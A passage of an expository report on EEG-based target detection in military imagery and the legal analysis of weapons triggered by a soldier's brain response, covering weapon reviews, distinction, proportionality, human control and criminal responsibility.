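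The pictures appeared once a second, which gave viewers enough time to press a button, but the researchers did not ask them to. If a fifth of the 250 test pictures went to a person, showing those 50 with at least three fillers between one and the next would take more than three minutes. In that time the person could have answered all 50 by hand, probably more accurately than the EEG classifier, as viewers did in the Swiss image-search experiment.

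The network was also not an especially strong baseline. It had general training on everyday photographs, and the researchers then trained only its final layers on about 2,000 camouflage pictures. They also chose the share of answers to replace by comparing results on the test pictures, which tends to make the combination of network and EEG look better than it is. A newer network with more training would probably classify more of the pictures correctly and with high confidence, leaving fewer for the EEG to improve.

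### Model tanks seen from a drone

Li and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a system for finding military targets in aerial pictures. A drone photographed toy armoured vehicles and aircraft in simple outdoor scenes, and other pictures showed models in more complicated scenes. Software outlined suspicious regions, and ten students wearing EEG caps searched them for the target. An eye tracker recorded which region each student was looking at, so the program could match the brain response to that region.

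Each picture stayed on the screen for three or four seconds, and the students had to look at each region for half a second. This avoids the problem of targets appearing away from where the viewer is looking, but it gives up the speed that first made EEG attractive.

The combined system learned from 13,405 image-EEG pairs. It had three networks, one using images, one using EEG and one using both, and each was trained partly to match the others' outputs. Li and colleagues report that the combined system outperformed competing methods and that the joint training also improved the image and EEG networks.

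The test conditions may have favoured the EEG. To imitate poor viewing conditions, the researchers added noise to two-thirds of the validation pictures. They describe doing this while preparing the image data, after the students had viewed the scenes. If so, the image network had to work from noisy pictures, while the EEG came from people who had seen clean ones. In real use, a drone with a bad camera would also give the person a bad picture.

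### New viewers and new targets

A practical system would have to work for a new operator without a long training session. According to *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025), several decoders now do about as well on new users as decoders trained on those users, provided the scene and the type of target stay the same. Performance declines significantly when the task changes.

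This is a serious limitation for military use. A decoder trained on people looking for ships may fail when an operator starts looking for trucks, and there will often be little training data for the new target. The same lack of examples limits the image network. The proposed remedy is to combine the EEG with knowledge drawn from language and images. Such a system should also be tested without the EEG to measure how much of its accuracy comes from the viewer's brain.

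*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) tries to work without any labelled training examples. Participants watched two faces a second, and 28.5 per cent of the faces were related to a target face. For each face, the program combined a numerical description of the picture with 203 numbers from the EEG, one for each of 29 electrodes in each of seven time windows. This could spare an operator the usual calibration, but a military user would still need pictures with known answers to check whether the decoder had settled on the right target.

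Most decoders also separate only targets from non-targets. *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (2025) explains that different kinds of target evoke very similar brain responses, and adds eye-movement data to help distinguish them. Without additional data of this kind, the system could not identify whether an operator looking for both tanks and ambulances had seen a tank or an ambulance.

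*Influence of Video Dynamics on EEG-based Single-Trial Video Target Surveillance System* (2023) found that a decoder can fail when the movement in a video repeats at regular intervals. The repetition produces its own pattern in the EEG, and the decoder learns that pattern instead of the response to the target. Footage from a drone circling the same buildings might create a similar problem.

Averaging the scores of several viewers can make the signal much stronger. If their errors are independent, the d of the average grows with the square root of the number of viewers. Four viewers with an AUC of 0.77 each would then reach about 0.93 together. In practice they would gain less, because a well-hidden truck is hard for all of them to spot.

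The US Army tested pooling during a ten-year research programme. Touryan and Lee (2021), in *Cognition and Neuroergonomics Collaborative Technology Alliance Final Report*, describe combining EEG scores from 16 people who looked for targets in a virtual environment. In one task, some participants searched for motorcycles and others for Humvees. Ranking the objects by each group's combined scores correctly showed which type of vehicle that group was looking for. This is good evidence that the pooled signal depends on what people are told to look for. It does not establish that the system would find a particular hidden vehicle, and having 16 people watch the same scene is a poor way to address a shortage of analysts.

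### Measuring the analyst instead

Some researchers now use the same brain responses to assess AI systems. Wang (2019), in *Cortically coupled image computing*, showed people computer-generated images in rapid succession and used their EEG to score the programs that made the images. The scores agreed better with people's judgments than several standard measures did. Wang then trained a neural network to predict the score from the image alone, so that people would not have to view later images.

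SENSE is the NGA's project with HRL to measure analysts as they work with AI tools. HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Make SENSE of Analyst Neuro-Ergonomics* (2023) explains that the system combines signs of an analyst's mental state with her accuracy, the amount of imagery she gets through and how quickly she tires. A tool might speed up her work at first and then overload her, which a short trial would miss.

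Evelyn Kim, who leads the project, said that an analyst's task "becomes confirming objects that a new tool detects". In the analyst programs of 2005, the person found the target and the computer recorded it. SENSE is meant for people approving targets that a computer has found, as already happens with machine-generated targets in war.

HRL's announcement came at the start of the project and gives no results. Measuring only fatigue and speed would not show whether an analyst was still checking the tool's work, since someone who accepts every detection can be both fast and well rested. Engineers could test this by planting false detections among the real ones and counting how many the analyst rejects.

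## A legal review of weapons that fire on a reactive brain signal

When an analyst accepts a false detection, someone can still correct it before anyone fires. No one can if her brain response fires the weapon directly. DARPA's systems did not work this way, but *Merging man and machine* (Koecke 2025), published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, reviews the legality of a hypothetical gun that would. Koecke concludes that the law of armed conflict already forbids such a gun, because the soldier could not stop a shot his brain had triggered. She is probably right about the gun she describes, but her reasoning relies too heavily on the idea that the brain responds before the soldier is aware of the target.

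### Two ways to fire the same gun

Koecke imagines an unmanned ground vehicle with a machine gun and a 360-degree camera. A soldier controls it from a distance through a brain implant, which picks up a clearer signal than an EEG cap.

In Mode A, an active interface, the soldier looks around with the camera, finds a target and decides to attack. He then imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The computer recognises that brain activity and fires the gun. This saves only a little time, because he still has to make the decision.

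Mode B is a reactive interface. A program shows the soldier pictures of the vehicle's surroundings in rapid succession, and he looks for lawful targets. According to Koecke, the soldier's brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees a target, before he becomes aware of it. The computer treats the response as an order to fire. The soldier can disconnect himself at any time, but he does not decide on each shot.

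Koecke writes in her abstract that this gun fires if the soldier "deems the target lawful". A P300 can't establish that the soldier has made that judgment, because lawfulness isn't visible in a picture the way a rifle is. In practice, the soldier would be looking for armed men, and the gun would fire at people who looked like them.

### Is the soldier part of the weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider how soldiers would normally be expected to use it. The United States has not joined the treaty but conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy (Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, 2016, *Soldier 2.0*).

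Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, reported that only nine of the treaty's 158 parties had set up formal procedures for these reviews, and that states keep the content of their reviews confidential. Koecke's article is therefore a useful public example of the reasoning, although she limits it to wars between states.

She must first establish that Article 36 covers the interface. She considers the soldier part of a weapon system, and therefore a "means of warfare". Here she relies on the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, whose definition of a weapon system includes the personnel the weapon needs to work. The soldier is not himself a weapon, in her view, because he remains free to act and can end the connection. She also contrasts the interface with a rifle, which an enemy could capture and fire. Capturing the soldier wouldn't let an enemy use the vehicle's gun in the same way, because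 the gun depends on that soldier's brain.

The comparison is not convincing, because a rifle with a fingerprint lock also fires only for its owner, and nobody would call the owner part of the rifle. If a weapon system includes everyone it needs to work, the crew of an ordinary tank is part of one too. Koecke could accept this, but then the brain connection would no longer explain the soldier's special status.

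Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner offer a simpler answer, which is to review the technology and treat the soldier as a person. A neural interface that operates armed drones is a means of warfare because it is part of a weapon system. This is enough to require a review of Mode B, but the reviewers would still have to test the gun with a soldier connected to it.

Calling the soldier a means of warfare, as Koecke does, also carries a risk. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge who wrote about these interfaces on the Red Cross committee's law blog in 2025, warns that implants might lead people to regard soldiers as components or "platforms" and weaken their legal protection. Koecke tries to prevent this by insisting that the soldier remains a combatant with all the rights and duties of one. Her conclusion about Mode B doesn't depend on the label, so dropping it would be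 safer.

### Distinction and proportionality

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. A machine gun can meet this requirement because a soldier can aim it at a particular person. Koecke therefore asks whether controlling the gun through brain signals still allows the soldier to choose the right person.

Deciding whether someone is a lawful target can be difficult because some fighters wear no uniform, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has shot a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode A, the soldier can wait and look around for the wolf, but in Mode B, the soldier's brain response to seeing the rifle may fire the weapon before there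 is time to look.

Koecke also cites a 2017 US Army report by Marathe and colleagues on an experiment in which people had to engage armed figures and spare unarmed ones. Median error rates were between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. In a street where few people are armed, even these rates would mean that a large share of those shot were unarmed. Suppose 10 of 100 people in view are armed and the system makes mistakes equally often with armed and unarmed people. At 5 per cent, it would shoot about 9 or 10 armed people and 4 or 5 unarmed ones, so about a third of those shot would be unarmed. At 12 per cent, more than half would be.

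Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Koecke sees no special problem for Mode A, since the soldier can weigh harm against advantage as well as he could with any remote weapon.

She does not rule out that a soldier using Mode B could make a rough estimate of proportionality subconsciously. Soldiers under fire rarely reason through such questions in words, and according to an official commentary on the treaty, proportionality is a matter of "common sense and good faith". She objects to Mode B because the soldier could not guide, predict or veto the result.

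A more basic objection is that the gun receives only a classifier's score, regardless of what the subconscious can do. Even if part of the soldier's brain had registered five children beside the gunman, the score might not change, or might change for some other reason. To pass a proportionality test, the developers would have to show that the gun fires less readily as the expected civilian harm grows. None of the EEG target detection experiments described so far tested this.

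### The duty to choose a safer method

Article 57 of the Protocol also requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to do what is feasible to verify their targets. Koecke uses this duty to answer a supporter of Mode B who says that thorough testing is enough.

A supporter of these weapons might propose a simulation in which a soldier's brain responses select targets and the soldier then reviews the same scenes without time pressure. If his considered judgments nearly always agreed with his brain responses, the developers could predict that the weapon would act as he intended.

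Koecke replies that a safer method is available, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously. She thinks Mode B could never choose targets better than Mode A. The Swiss image-search experiment supports her, since viewers did better by pressing a key than the classifier did using their EEG. But "never" is too strong, because a shot half a second earlier might save civilians if a truck bomb were approaching a crowded checkpoint.

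The remaining argument, from military necessity, is that an army needs Mode B's speed to keep up with its enemy. Koecke replies that if the law forbids Mode B, it forbids it for both sides, so neither gains an advantage. Koecke also argues that an army that speeds up the fighting by using Mode B cannot then cite that speed as its reason for using it.

Neither reply helps an army whose enemy uses fully autonomous guns. Koecke accepts that software might choose targets better than a person, so her argument from precautions does not rule out such guns in the same way. Autonomous guns could also be faster than Mode B. Koecke and Noll both assume that the brain recognises targets faster than a computer can, but an ordinary vision program can now process a picture in well under a tenth of a second. An army that wanted speed above all would therefore have little reason to wait for a soldier's brain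 response, which weakens the military case for Mode B.

Koecke also acknowledges that many lawyers would disagree with this step because they would consider precautions only when a commander plans a particular attack, not when a state decides whether to acquire a weapon. In their view, the risks of Mode B would require great care in using it but would not make it unlawful to develop or buy. She calls her broader reading a good-faith attempt to interpret the law and suggests erring on the side of caution.

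### From human control to the missing veto

Koecke then considers meaningful human control, a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons. The phrase does not appear in the Protocol, and states and scholars disagree about what it requires. She uses it to mean a person's ability to ensure that a weapon is used lawfully. If the soldier intends to attack only lawful targets, the gun should, with reasonable certainty, fire only at lawful targets.

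Writers on autonomous weapons often ask whether a person must order each attack, supervise it with the power to intervene, or neither. Koecke adopts supervision as the minimum for Mode B, so the conscious soldier has to be able to supervise his own brain response. She then applies a model by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, which has three parts:

- **Awareness:** the soldier must understand the mission, the interface, and the conditions in which his brain responses lead to mistakes. Koecke thinks that training and simulation could achieve this.
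- **Choice of weapon:** he must be able to decide whether Mode B suits the situation. He can, because he can leave it switched off.
- **Control during use:** he must be able to adjust the weapon as conditions change, for instance by limiting how many targets it may shoot in a given time, and to abort an attack.

Mode B fails only on the last point. The soldier can set limits, but according to Koecke he cannot cancel an individual shot, because the brain signal comes before he is aware of the target. Without a veto, he cannot make sure that the gun's fire complies with distinction and proportionality, so she finds Mode B unlawful from the outset.

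That finding seems too broad. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon in some *or* all circumstances, so a reviewer can approve it for limited uses. Suppose the soldier were watching for incoming rockets over open sea, and the gun could fire only at them. A mistake would rarely endanger anyone, and there would be no surrendering crew or nearby village to consider. Koecke's reasons apply to the use she reviewed, a gun that shoots people on land, but they do not show that every weapon with a reactive trigger is unlawful.

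### If the soldier is aware of the target

The masking experiments suggest that the P300 usually occurs as a person becomes aware of a target or shortly afterwards. If so, Koecke is wrong to describe the signal in Mode B as subconscious, at least when it is a P300. Her conclusion can still hold, because a person can be aware of a target without having time to stop a shot. A soldier might consciously see the rifle after 350 milliseconds and the gun might fire at 500, before he could notice the dead wolf or move a finger.

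False alarms provide an even better reason, and they don't depend on unconscious detection. Suppose the soldier sees a farmer with a rake and correctly recognises him as harmless, but the classifier mistakes noise in the recording for a target response and the gun fires. Being fully aware of the farmer gives the soldier no control over this shot, because he has no warning that there is anything to veto.

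But Koecke goes too far in calling a veto impossible, because how much time the soldier has depends on the design. With a classifier as slow as San Diego's or Honeywell's, he could sometimes press "stop" before the computer had produced a score, though he could also have pressed "fire" in that time.

### Adding a veto

A designer could respond to Koecke's criticism by adding a delay before the gun fires. When the classifier detects a target response, the screen would freeze on the picture, and the gun would fire unless the soldier pressed a button. The soldier could then supervise each shot, so this version might meet Koecke's standard if the delay is long enough.

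The length of the wait determines whether the brain signal saves any time. Let j be the time the soldier needs to judge a picture after it appears, and m the time he needs to press a button. With an ordinary trigger, the gun fires at j + m. With a veto, he needs the same time to judge the picture and the same time to press "stop", so the gun must not fire before

$$j + m$$

which is exactly when it would have fired without the brain signal.

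For example, a soldier might need 2 seconds to judge a scene and 0.2 seconds to press a button, so an ordinary gun would fire after 2.2 seconds. Suppose Mode B detects his brain response after 0.5 seconds and then waits one second. It fires after 1.5 seconds, 0.7 seconds sooner than the ordinary gun. But to stop it he has to decide within 1.3 seconds instead of 2, so all 0.7 seconds come out of his time to judge.

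A fixed wait can even be slower than an ordinary trigger, because the designer has to make the wait long enough for difficult scenes, while a soldier with a trigger can fire as soon as he has decided.

Another problem with a veto is that the gun fires if the soldier does nothing, even when he is distracted or wounded, or does not understand what the frozen picture shows. Requiring his approval would be safer, because he would have to accept the shot as his own decision. But the gun would then fire on his approval, and the brain response would only have picked out the picture for him.

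A program might also use a brain signal to veto an attack. Gielas describes experiments in which people watched a machine make a mistake and their brains produced a measurable response, called an error-related potential. An interface that used this response would be reactive, but Koecke's objection would apply less strongly, because a false alarm would stop a shot instead of firing one. A false alarm could still cause harm if the weapon was defending people, and the absence of an error signal could not count as approval.

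### Noll's case for reasons in words

Noll, a professor of international law at Lund University, reached a similar conclusion about time in 2014. He defines a neuroweapon as a weapon that uses brain activity without involving consciousness before an attack. He asks whether its operator can apply the law at all, which is a more demanding test than whether the weapon usually hits lawful targets.

Noll begins with proportionality, which requires a person to imagine the likely civilian losses and compare them with a military gain, although the two have no common measure. He doubts that anyone can do this unconsciously and at high speed. The brain may quickly detect a man with a rifle, but recognising him as a lawful target means comparing what one sees with legal criteria. Noll thinks this requires language, and points out that commanders discuss their decisions with legal advisers because nobody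 can reduce the rules to a script.

A superior could supply the missing reasons by reviewing each target before the weapon fires. But a proper review would use up the time the weapon was meant to save. Noll also doubts that armies would review targets properly. The reviewer would know that every second she spent made the weapon less competitive, and she might trust the brain signal because it seemed scientific. Both would make her reluctant to reject a target.

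Noll tests his own argument by imagining software that learns the law from experts. Researchers record the experts' brain activity, eye movements and spoken judgments as they work through simulated attacks. The software learns patterns in their decisions, and the experts correct its mistakes. Once deployed, it handles ordinary cases by itself and passes unusual ones to a commander with a legal adviser. Someone who believes that thinking is only brain activity might say that this weapon applies the law. Noll replies that the software has copied the experts' decisions but separated them from the discussion that produced them and could change them.

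Koecke's point about soldiers under fire is a good answer to the strict version of Noll's view. If every lawful shot required an inner debate in words, few soldiers in a firefight would be acting lawfully. But one can defend a weaker version, that a soldier should be able to explain afterwards why he fired, and would have held back if he had noticed a good reason to. A soldier who fires a rifle within half a second can meet this standard by saying, "He was aiming at us." In Mode B he might give the same explanation and be wrong about the cause, because the gun fired on a classifier's score that may have had nothing to do with where the man was aiming.

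### Search time and firing time

Noll's dilemma applies to the interval between seeing a target and shooting at it. Military searchers spend much of their time looking at places with no target, and a brain signal can shorten this search time without rushing the decision to attack.

A soldier who looked at 600 pictures of an area for one second each would need ten minutes. At five pictures a second, he would see them all in two minutes. If the classifier flagged 30 and he studied each for ten seconds, the review would add five minutes. He would finish in seven minutes instead of ten and give each flagged picture ten seconds of attention instead of one. These figures are invented, but the simulated patrol by Ries and colleagues also saved time, even with a second look.

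Noll's argument therefore does not cover nomination with later review, and neither does his definition of a neuroweapon. He nevertheless cites DARPA's analyst program and an Army experiment on detecting targets in video as signs that neuroweapons are coming, though both are better evidence that brain signals can help people search.

A system that only nominates targets may still require a legal review. Koecke cites Justin McClelland, who writes on weapon reviews, for the view that a system that analyses data and proposes targets can be integral to the targeting decision. A reviewer would want to know how many civilians the system flags, what the analyst sees when she checks a flag, and whether she has enough time to reject it. If commanders shorten that check until she approves nearly everything, even a good nomination system can in effect trigger attacks, and do so badly.

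The duty to take precautions can also favour such a system. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner report that most states see no obligation to acquire new technology, but that a state which already has it must use it when feasible. They mention neural displays that detect threats a soldier has overlooked. If brain-assisted searching reliably helped soldiers tell fighters from civilians, a commander who had the equipment might have to explain not using it.

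### Who thinks existing law is enough

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner have the most confidence in the existing rules. In their view, enhancement technology may help soldiers comply with the law, or change what counts as a feasible precaution, but it "does not directly affect the content of the legal rules". Koecke also relies on existing law, though she has to read it broadly to conclude that it forbids Mode B.

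Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, are optimistic but expect more difficulty. They write that new questions do not necessarily mean "that the law cannot answer them", and urge engineers to deal with legal problems while they can still change the designs. One of their concerns is a two-way interface that sends an AI system's warnings directly into a soldier's brain. The soldier would technically make the decision, but he might be unable to tell a warning from his own perception and would have little time to question it. They suggest that a weapon review may need to cover both the accuracy of such warnings and their effect on the soldier's actions.

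Lubell and Al-Khateeb also raise a problem with surrender that Koecke's review leaves out. A soldier who surrenders has to stop fighting, but he can't take off an implant. His captors might fear that he could still send information or order a strike, and might refuse to treat him as a prisoner. They propose that he declare the implant and switch it off in a way the enemy can verify. An EEG cap would avoid most of this difficulty, because he could remove it.

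Gielas sees a stronger case for new rules. A complete ban on military brain-computer interfaces could hold back medical research, so she discusses narrower prohibitions modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. One option would forbid using these interfaces to control weapons directly. It would be easier to enforce than a rule about subconscious signals, because inspectors would only have to find a connection between the interface and the weapon. But it would also forbid Mode A, which Koecke considers lawful.

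Noll thinks that the operators of neuroweapons could not apply the rules, and a better-drafted rule would not solve that. He does not say that the rules need rewriting. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe their primer for the UN's disarmament institute as a preliminary survey of the risks, and list human control over weapons and legal implications under separate headings. This division is sensible because a weapon might satisfy one reading of the law and still leave its operator with little real control.

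### The US directive and the UN talks

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That version does not mention brain signals, though a later amendment might.

Whether the directive's stricter rules for autonomous weapons would cover Mode B depends on who selects the target. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, while semi-autonomous ones do not. A developer could argue that the soldier selects the target because his brain responds to it. A critic could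 answer that the classifier selects it, since the soldier has made no choice. Under either classification, the designers would have to explain how an involuntary response amounts to judgment.

States discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. The group's mandate leads up to a review conference due in November 2026. As of early October, the talks have produced no binding rules.

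The group's drafts from 2024 and 2025 concerned weapons that identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention in those tasks. They did not mention neural signals either. Mode B could fall outside this definition because a human takes part in every attack, if only by looking at a picture. Negotiators could cover Mode B by specifying that human intervention requires a conscious decision and that a brain response to a picture does not count.

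## Who is responsible when a brain response triggers an unlawful attack

In *Brave New World*, White (2008) imagined drones and missiles that fire on an operator's brain response, before the operator has made a conscious decision. He thought such weapons were probably lawful, which Koecke disputes, but he doubted that a prosecutor could convict the operator of a war crime if one killed civilians. He therefore proposed holding commanders and weapon designers responsible more often. His doubts about convicting the operator are mostly sound, but his proposal would need a new offence rather than a wider version of an existing rule.

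Suppose a soldier in an EEG cap watches ten pictures a second from an armed drone, looking for men with rifles. One picture shows a farmer carrying a rake, with his daughter beside him. The classifier's score passes the threshold, and the drone fires half a second after the picture appeared, killing them both. The soldier may have mistaken the rake for a rifle, or he may have seen that it was a rake while noise in the EEG pushed the score over the threshold.

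### The voluntary act

White analyses the war crime of wilful killing. The prosecutor must prove that the soldier killed someone whom the Geneva Conventions protect, during an international war, and that he knew the victim was protected. Like most crimes, it also requires an *actus reus* (a voluntary act or a culpable failure to act) and a *mens rea* (a guilty state of mind). White notes that other charges might apply, such as intentionally directing attacks against civilians. That charge probably fits a drone strike better, because the Geneva Convention on civilians mainly protects people in an enemy's power.

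Some legal definitions of an act require bodily movement, and the soldier's body did not move. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, defines an act as a bodily movement and treats reflexes and convulsions as involuntary. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018), in *Doing Things with Thoughts*, point out that a literal reading would excuse even someone who used a brain-computer interface to cause harm on purpose. They suggest extending the definition to mental acts that have effects in the outside world, but warn that this could expose private thoughts to criminal law. For example, a person might then commit an offence by having sexual thoughts that embarrass someone who knows about them.

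The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not define a voluntary act. According to White, the drafters dropped their definition because they could not agree on when a failure to act should count. He gives two traditional reasons for requiring an act: courts had no direct evidence of what people were thinking, and it is unfair to punish people for bad thoughts alone. Brain recordings might weaken the first reason, but they do not affect the second.

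In a common P300 interface for paralysed people, letters flash on a screen and the user selects one by paying attention to it. Steinert and colleagues regard this as her action, because she intends to select the letter and directs her attention to do so. The soldier chose only a category, men with rifles, and did not choose to shoot this man. One could argue that choosing the category is enough to make the shot his act. That would include a shot at a real gunman, and also the shot at the farmer if the soldier mistook the rake for a rifle. But if noise in the EEG triggered the shot, it did not carry out any choice of his.

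A soldier who hated the farmer and wanted him dead would not be guilty of murder merely because noise in the EEG triggered the attack. Steinert and colleagues discuss a well-known puzzle in which Bob wants to shoot the sheriff, becomes so nervous that his finger cramps, and fires by accident. Bob's wish caused the shot, but he did not control its start, so the shooting was not his action. On their account, a movement is an action only if the person starts it or can guide it.

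The voluntary act would be easy to establish if the soldier were secretly looking for farmers. The P300 depends on what the viewer is looking for, so the drone would fire at farmers because he had chosen them as his targets.

A prosecutor could also point to an earlier act, such as the soldier's switching on the drone. New York's highest court accepted similar reasoning in *People v. Decina* (1956). It allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he knew when he chose to drive that he was prone to seizures. Under this reasoning, the soldier's guilt would depend on what he knew when he switched on the drone.

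### What Libet's experiments add

White also relies on an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, in which volunteers flexed a wrist whenever they liked and noted when they became aware of intending to move. Brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the conscious decision came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet suggested that people can still veto the movement for roughly 100 milliseconds after that decision. White argues that a weapon responding to the early activity could deprive its operator of this veto, and therefore of conscious control.

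The order of events in the brain cannot by itself excuse the soldier. If Libet is right, similar brain activity also precedes the decision to pull an ordinary trigger, so the excuse would cover almost every killer. White quotes the legal scholar Stephen Morse's objection: "Brains do not commit crimes; people commit crimes." The soldier's better excuse is that the drone fired before he could stop it, which is true even if he was fully aware of the farmer. This excuse also avoids a dispute over how long a person has to veto an act. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that Libet's figure assumes people cannot start considering a veto until they are conscious of what they might want to veto.

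### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

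White thought that recklessness might be enough for a conviction, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted it for similar crimes. ICC judges later held, in a 2009 decision in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that Article 30 does not cover recklessness. Proving that the soldier knew about some risk to civilians would therefore probably not be enough.

| What happened | Voluntary act | Intent and knowledge |
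|---|---|---|
| He mistook the rake for a rifle | Arguable | No, because he believed the farmer was armed |
| He saw a rake, but noise fired the drone | Only the earlier act of switching it on | No, because he did not mean to fire |
| He was secretly looking for farmers | Yes | Yes |

A soldier who makes an honest mistake with an ordinary rifle would also lack the required intent. The brain interface creates a new problem mainly when noise in the EEG signal makes the drone fire, because the soldier can then kill someone he has correctly recognised as harmless.

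Knowledge of the drone's error rate could make a conviction possible without proof of recklessness. Let q be the chance that the drone shoots any one harmless person it shows to the soldier. If the errors are independent, the chance that it shoots at least one of n harmless people is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If q is 5 per cent and 100 harmless people are present, the chance that the drone shoots at least one of them is 99.4 per cent. Anyone who switches it on with these figures in mind knows that it will almost certainly shoot a civilian. If q is one in 10,000, the chance is only about 1 per cent, which is a risk rather than something that will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the attack was unlawful, since the law permits some attacks that are expected to kill civilians. The commander and the developer are more likely than the soldier to know the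 error rate.

### White's proposal for commanders and designers

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to control their forces. White writes that prosecutors at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to prove that the accused was a superior, knew or had reason to suspect that subordinates were committing or about to commit war crimes, and failed to take appropriate measures to prevent them. He would extend the doctrine to people who approve a brain-triggered or autonomous weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes, including its civilian designers.

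White has good reasons for considering the responsibility of people other than the operator. Senior officers and designers can see classified test results, while the operator probably does not know how often the weapon makes mistakes. White reports that the drone pilots of his time had less specialised training than ordinary pilots, and that one of the Army's best drone pilots was normally a cook. The threat of prosecution would also encourage designers to make more accurate weapons. Without it, a state could use brain-triggered weapons to shield its forces from punishment for serious crimes.

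The main difficulty is that command responsibility depends on a crime by the subordinate. The Rome Statute covers commanders who should have known about crimes by their forces, but there must still be a crime. If the soldier lacked intent, the commander had no war crime to prevent. Adding more people to the list of superiors would not solve this. Lawmakers would have to create a separate offence of approving a weapon despite an unreasonable risk to civilians, and it would have to apply whether or not the operator is guilty of anything. It could not apply to earlier attacks, because criminal law does not allow punishment under a rule that did not exist at the time.

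Designers are harder to hold responsible, since they do not command soldiers. White cites the trial of the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison used in Nazi gas chambers, after the Second World War. The court convicted them because they knew that the gas was being used to kill people. An engineer who underestimates a false-alarm rate does not know that her system will lead to unlawful attacks. It would be unfair to call her a war criminal, although an engineer who hid bad test results might fairly be charged with a lesser offence.

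White's examples also suggest that states would be reluctant to prosecute. The United States protected Shiro Ishii, a leading figure in Japan's wartime biological weapons programme, in exchange for his research. A government that depends on a secret weapon may be just as unwilling to prosecute the weapon's designers or release its error rates.

Existing law covers the worst cases. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is not criminally responsible. A commander who sends the drone over a crowded market to kill shoppers could therefore be guilty while the soldier is innocent. The law still leaves a gap for people who were careless about civilian lives but did not intend or expect to kill civilians unlawfully.

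Lawyers are still discussing the same gap. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, list command responsibility and criminal liability among the difficult questions that military neurotechnology raises. New Law Journal's *Battle for the brain* (2026) summarises their article as saying that "pre-conscious weapons" could separate the criminal act (*actus reus*) from the guilty mind (*mens rea*), and that responsibility could move up to commanders who deploy systems beyond meaningful human control. The problem is worse when noise fires the drone, because the soldier then has no guilty mind and has done nothing beyond putting on the cap and starting the system. The present rules also do not automatically move responsibility to commanders.

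### Blame without a crime

An acquittal would not prove that the soldier was blameless, since people can be at fault without meeting the strict conditions for a war crime. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, assess responsibility by how much control a person had, what he could foresee and what he intended. They imagine Bob, whose robotic arm moves when he vividly imagines a movement. During an argument the arm punches someone, and Bob claims he didn't mean it. His excuse is more believable than it would be with an ordinary arm, because merely imagining the punch might have triggered it. They leave crimes aside because they assume crimes involve criminal intent, so their account does not directly settle who is responsible for an unlawful killing that nobody intended.

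Some philosophers hold people responsible for whatever expresses their values, including things they never chose. On this view, someone can be to blame for an unconscious prejudice because it reflects how she regards other people. Training can also make a fast response a person's own. A goalkeeper deserves credit for a save she had no time to think about, because she practised diving to stop shots.

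The soldier's P300 is much weaker evidence of his values, because it reflects the task more than his reasons for doing it. An aid worker searching the same pictures for armed men, so that her convoy could avoid them, should produce the same response. The soldier also trained to recognise rifles, not to shoot at everything that looks like one. If he mistook the rake for a rifle because he had learned to see every local man as an enemy, the mistake might reveal something about him, but also about his briefing. If noise in the signal made the drone fire, the shot revealed nothing about him.

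Bias in an earlier brain response would not settle who is responsible either. The study by Brancaleone and colleagues suggests that people who want to avoid prejudice may correct such a response a moment later. A drone triggered by that response would give the soldier no time to correct it.

On a stricter view, people are responsible only for responses they endorsed or could have stopped. The soldier did neither, so he is not responsible for the shot, even if he was aware of the farmer. This seems right for the shot itself, but the view would also excuse a soldier who willingly put on the cap knowing that the drone shot one harmless person in twenty.

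Philosophers deal with that kind of case by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no chance of avoiding a crash, but he is to blame because he chose to drink and drive. Rainey and colleagues similarly compare the user of an interface to an untrained driver, who does not know which gear to use but should have known not to drive. They suggest that using an interface can be reckless if the user knows he will only partly control it.

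They also assign less blame to people who need the device, so someone who cannot move without a brain-controlled wheelchair is less to blame for an accident than someone who uses the same chair for fun. The soldier fits neither case. He doesn't need the interface, because he could fire a drone with an ordinary trigger, but he wears it under orders. Blaming him for wearing it is fair only if he knew the risk and had a real chance to refuse. If his superiors told him the system was safe, the earlier choice that matters is their decision to order its use.

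### Half a second to stop the shot

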